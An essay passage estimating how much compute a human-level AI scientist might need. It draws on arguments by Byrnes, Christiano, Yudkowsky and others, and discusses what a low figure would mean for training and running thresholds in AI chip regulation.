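In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, Christiano said he found it "totally conceivable" that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would badly outcompete people at both. He compared this to chess, which once seemed to use all of a person's intelligence, but which a program with a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" can play far better than people. He thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, though nobody knows how much better.

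A crow's brain weighs roughly 10 grams, about 1/150 of a human's. If compute scaled with brain weight, an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain would imply about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the crow's. Bird brains pack neurons more densely than human brains, so the true figure could be several times higher.

Byrnes finds the comparison between chess and insects plausible, because a network like AlphaZero's has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. But operations give a different answer. AlphaZero applies its parameters to each of the 64 squares on the board, so judging one position can take up to

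2 × 50 million × 64 = 6 × 10⁹ FLOP

AlphaZero evaluated about 60,000 positions a second, which took up to 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's method, a honeybee with a billion synapses would use at most 10¹¹ FLOP/s. AlphaZero therefore isn't a good example, but Christiano may well be right about chess, because other programs beat every grandmaster while running on a phone.

The larger doubt is whether anyone could specialise a simple mind for science at all. The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in late 2021. Ngo thought instincts suited to a particular field greatly improve a mind's ability in it. He argued that a footballer with the right instincts will beat von Neumann at football, and that evolution had hardly begun to give people instincts for science. Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine that a mind as generally intelligent as a chimpanzee could become a superhuman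 scientist through specialisation. In his view, people are only just intelligent enough to do science, because it requires them to drop assumptions that used to work, invent ways of representing a problem and decide which questions to ask, in fields where there are too few examples to learn from. He said AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but can't invent the concepts that a science of tiny machines would need.

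Yudkowsky thought it unlikely but possible that an AI could be a skilful scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Ngo predicted that machines would be able to do mathematics without deep thought, as they can play the board game Go, and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics probably needed less deep thought than science.

The proofs of 2026 partly support Ngo, since AI did succeed at mathematics before laboratory science. They are little evidence about whether a crow-sized system could do science, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the model that produced them, and that model also learned a great deal besides mathematics. The small reasoning systems built so far either handle only one kind of puzzle or have too little knowledge. A crow-sized AI scientist remains possible, but nobody has built anything close to one.

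### A home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky has given the lowest figures, although he doubts that specialising a simple mind would work. He thinks the right algorithms could let general intelligence itself run on very little compute. In another exchange with Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take a hundred years or a thousand.

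A home computer of 1995 carried out around 10⁸ instructions a second. If a machine needs half of a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then k would have to be

10⁸ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁻⁷

so the design would have to be five million times as efficient as the brain's. Byrnes knows of no written justification for the claim. One critic objected that just a few operations on every pixel of a video would be too much for a 286. That objection fails against an AI that only reasons, because it doesn't need to process video. Memory is a better objection. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that nobody could fit enough knowledge of the world into that. For comparison, a 2026 project in the *‘AI hardware’ directory* runs a language-model-style network on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, but the network has only 25,000 parameters.

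Yudkowsky would also reject the product formula. He told Ngo that the brain's energy use is no guide to an AI's, because so many different steps lie between the energy and the thinking, and that the same is true of computation. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes this point through an imaginary conversation where he challenges Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky is right that the brain's compute can't show when AI will arrive or how much compute the first systems will use, but it can still show how much is enough if Carlsmith has counted the right things.

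In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues against Yudkowsky that an AI is unlikely to become vastly more intelligent than people within hours or days. He thinks the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency, which would leave little room for improvement. But his analysis covers the energy that signals and connections need and doesn't directly cover software, so a method that needed far fewer signals could still use much less energy.

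### What a low figure would mean for rules on chips

Governments can regulate AI through chips because advanced chips are scarce and large data centres are easy to find. Existing rules mostly concern training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. DeepSeek's training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was below both thresholds. Neither threshold limits the compute used to run a finished model.

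Rules on training also become much less effective once a model exists, because people can copy it. DeepSeek published R1's parameters for anyone to download. Byrnes expects the parameters of dangerous models to end up on the dark web sooner or later, and he points out that adapting a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, also lets developers avoid a compute threshold, because the small model needs little training of its own. Regulators could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but they would have to find out where the training data came from.

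A machine that learned as efficiently as a person might avoid the thresholds altogether. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work. At his upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that comes to

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 20 years × 3 × 10⁷ seconds per year = 6 × 10²² FLOP

which is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Today's methods are nowhere near this ratio. A forecast that Byrnes cites, which seems to extrapolate from language models, puts training at several hundred million times a year's running compute. Even with a human-like method, one gaming card would take 20 years to finish the training. Anyone in a hurry would need many cards and some way to divide the learning among them.

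Some proposals from 2025 would also restrict the compute used to run AI. Campaigners against superintelligence suggested caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running. The second cap is 100,000 times the middle estimate for a brain, so it would block an enormous system but allow one equivalent to a single dangerous scientist. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a much stricter treaty. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s, which would not require monitoring, still performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and R1 fits on nine.

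If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, a single AI could run on hardware far below even the treaty's limit. Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by the time he wrote, mostly to individuals, and no government tracks them. Electricity use wouldn't expose the owner either, because by his arithmetic, hardware that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost only about $2 an hour to run. He also thinks a low compute requirement undermines a common argument for developing AI sooner, before more chips accumulate for the first dangerous system to use, because there would already be far too many.

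Larger systems would still be stronger. If one card can run a human-level scientist, a data centre can run many thousands of them or something much more capable. A reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* adds that even an inefficient design can overcome its limits with enough material and energy. Some people conclude that the balance of power matters more than the minimum compute, because large and careful operators would stay ahead of small and careless ones.

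Byrnes disagrees, because the ability to make a pandemic doesn't depend on whether someone else has a better AI. The careful operators would have to use their advantage to protect everyone, and he doubts that they would. He notes that today's many clever people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His argument is stronger for biology than for computer networks, where a defender with a larger system could find and repair weaknesses before a smaller system exploits them.

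Rules on chips could also help for a while even if dangerous AI eventually needs very little compute. Byrnes's estimate is for a method that researchers have had about three years to improve, and the first systems to reach that level of capability may need far more compute. OpenAI trained its 2026 flagship on more than 100,000 chips, and a cluster that large would be hard to hide. But Byrnes warns that a start-up or university group might discover a much more efficient method on modest hardware. The first dangerous system could then be small, and rules that apply only to large clusters would not cover it.
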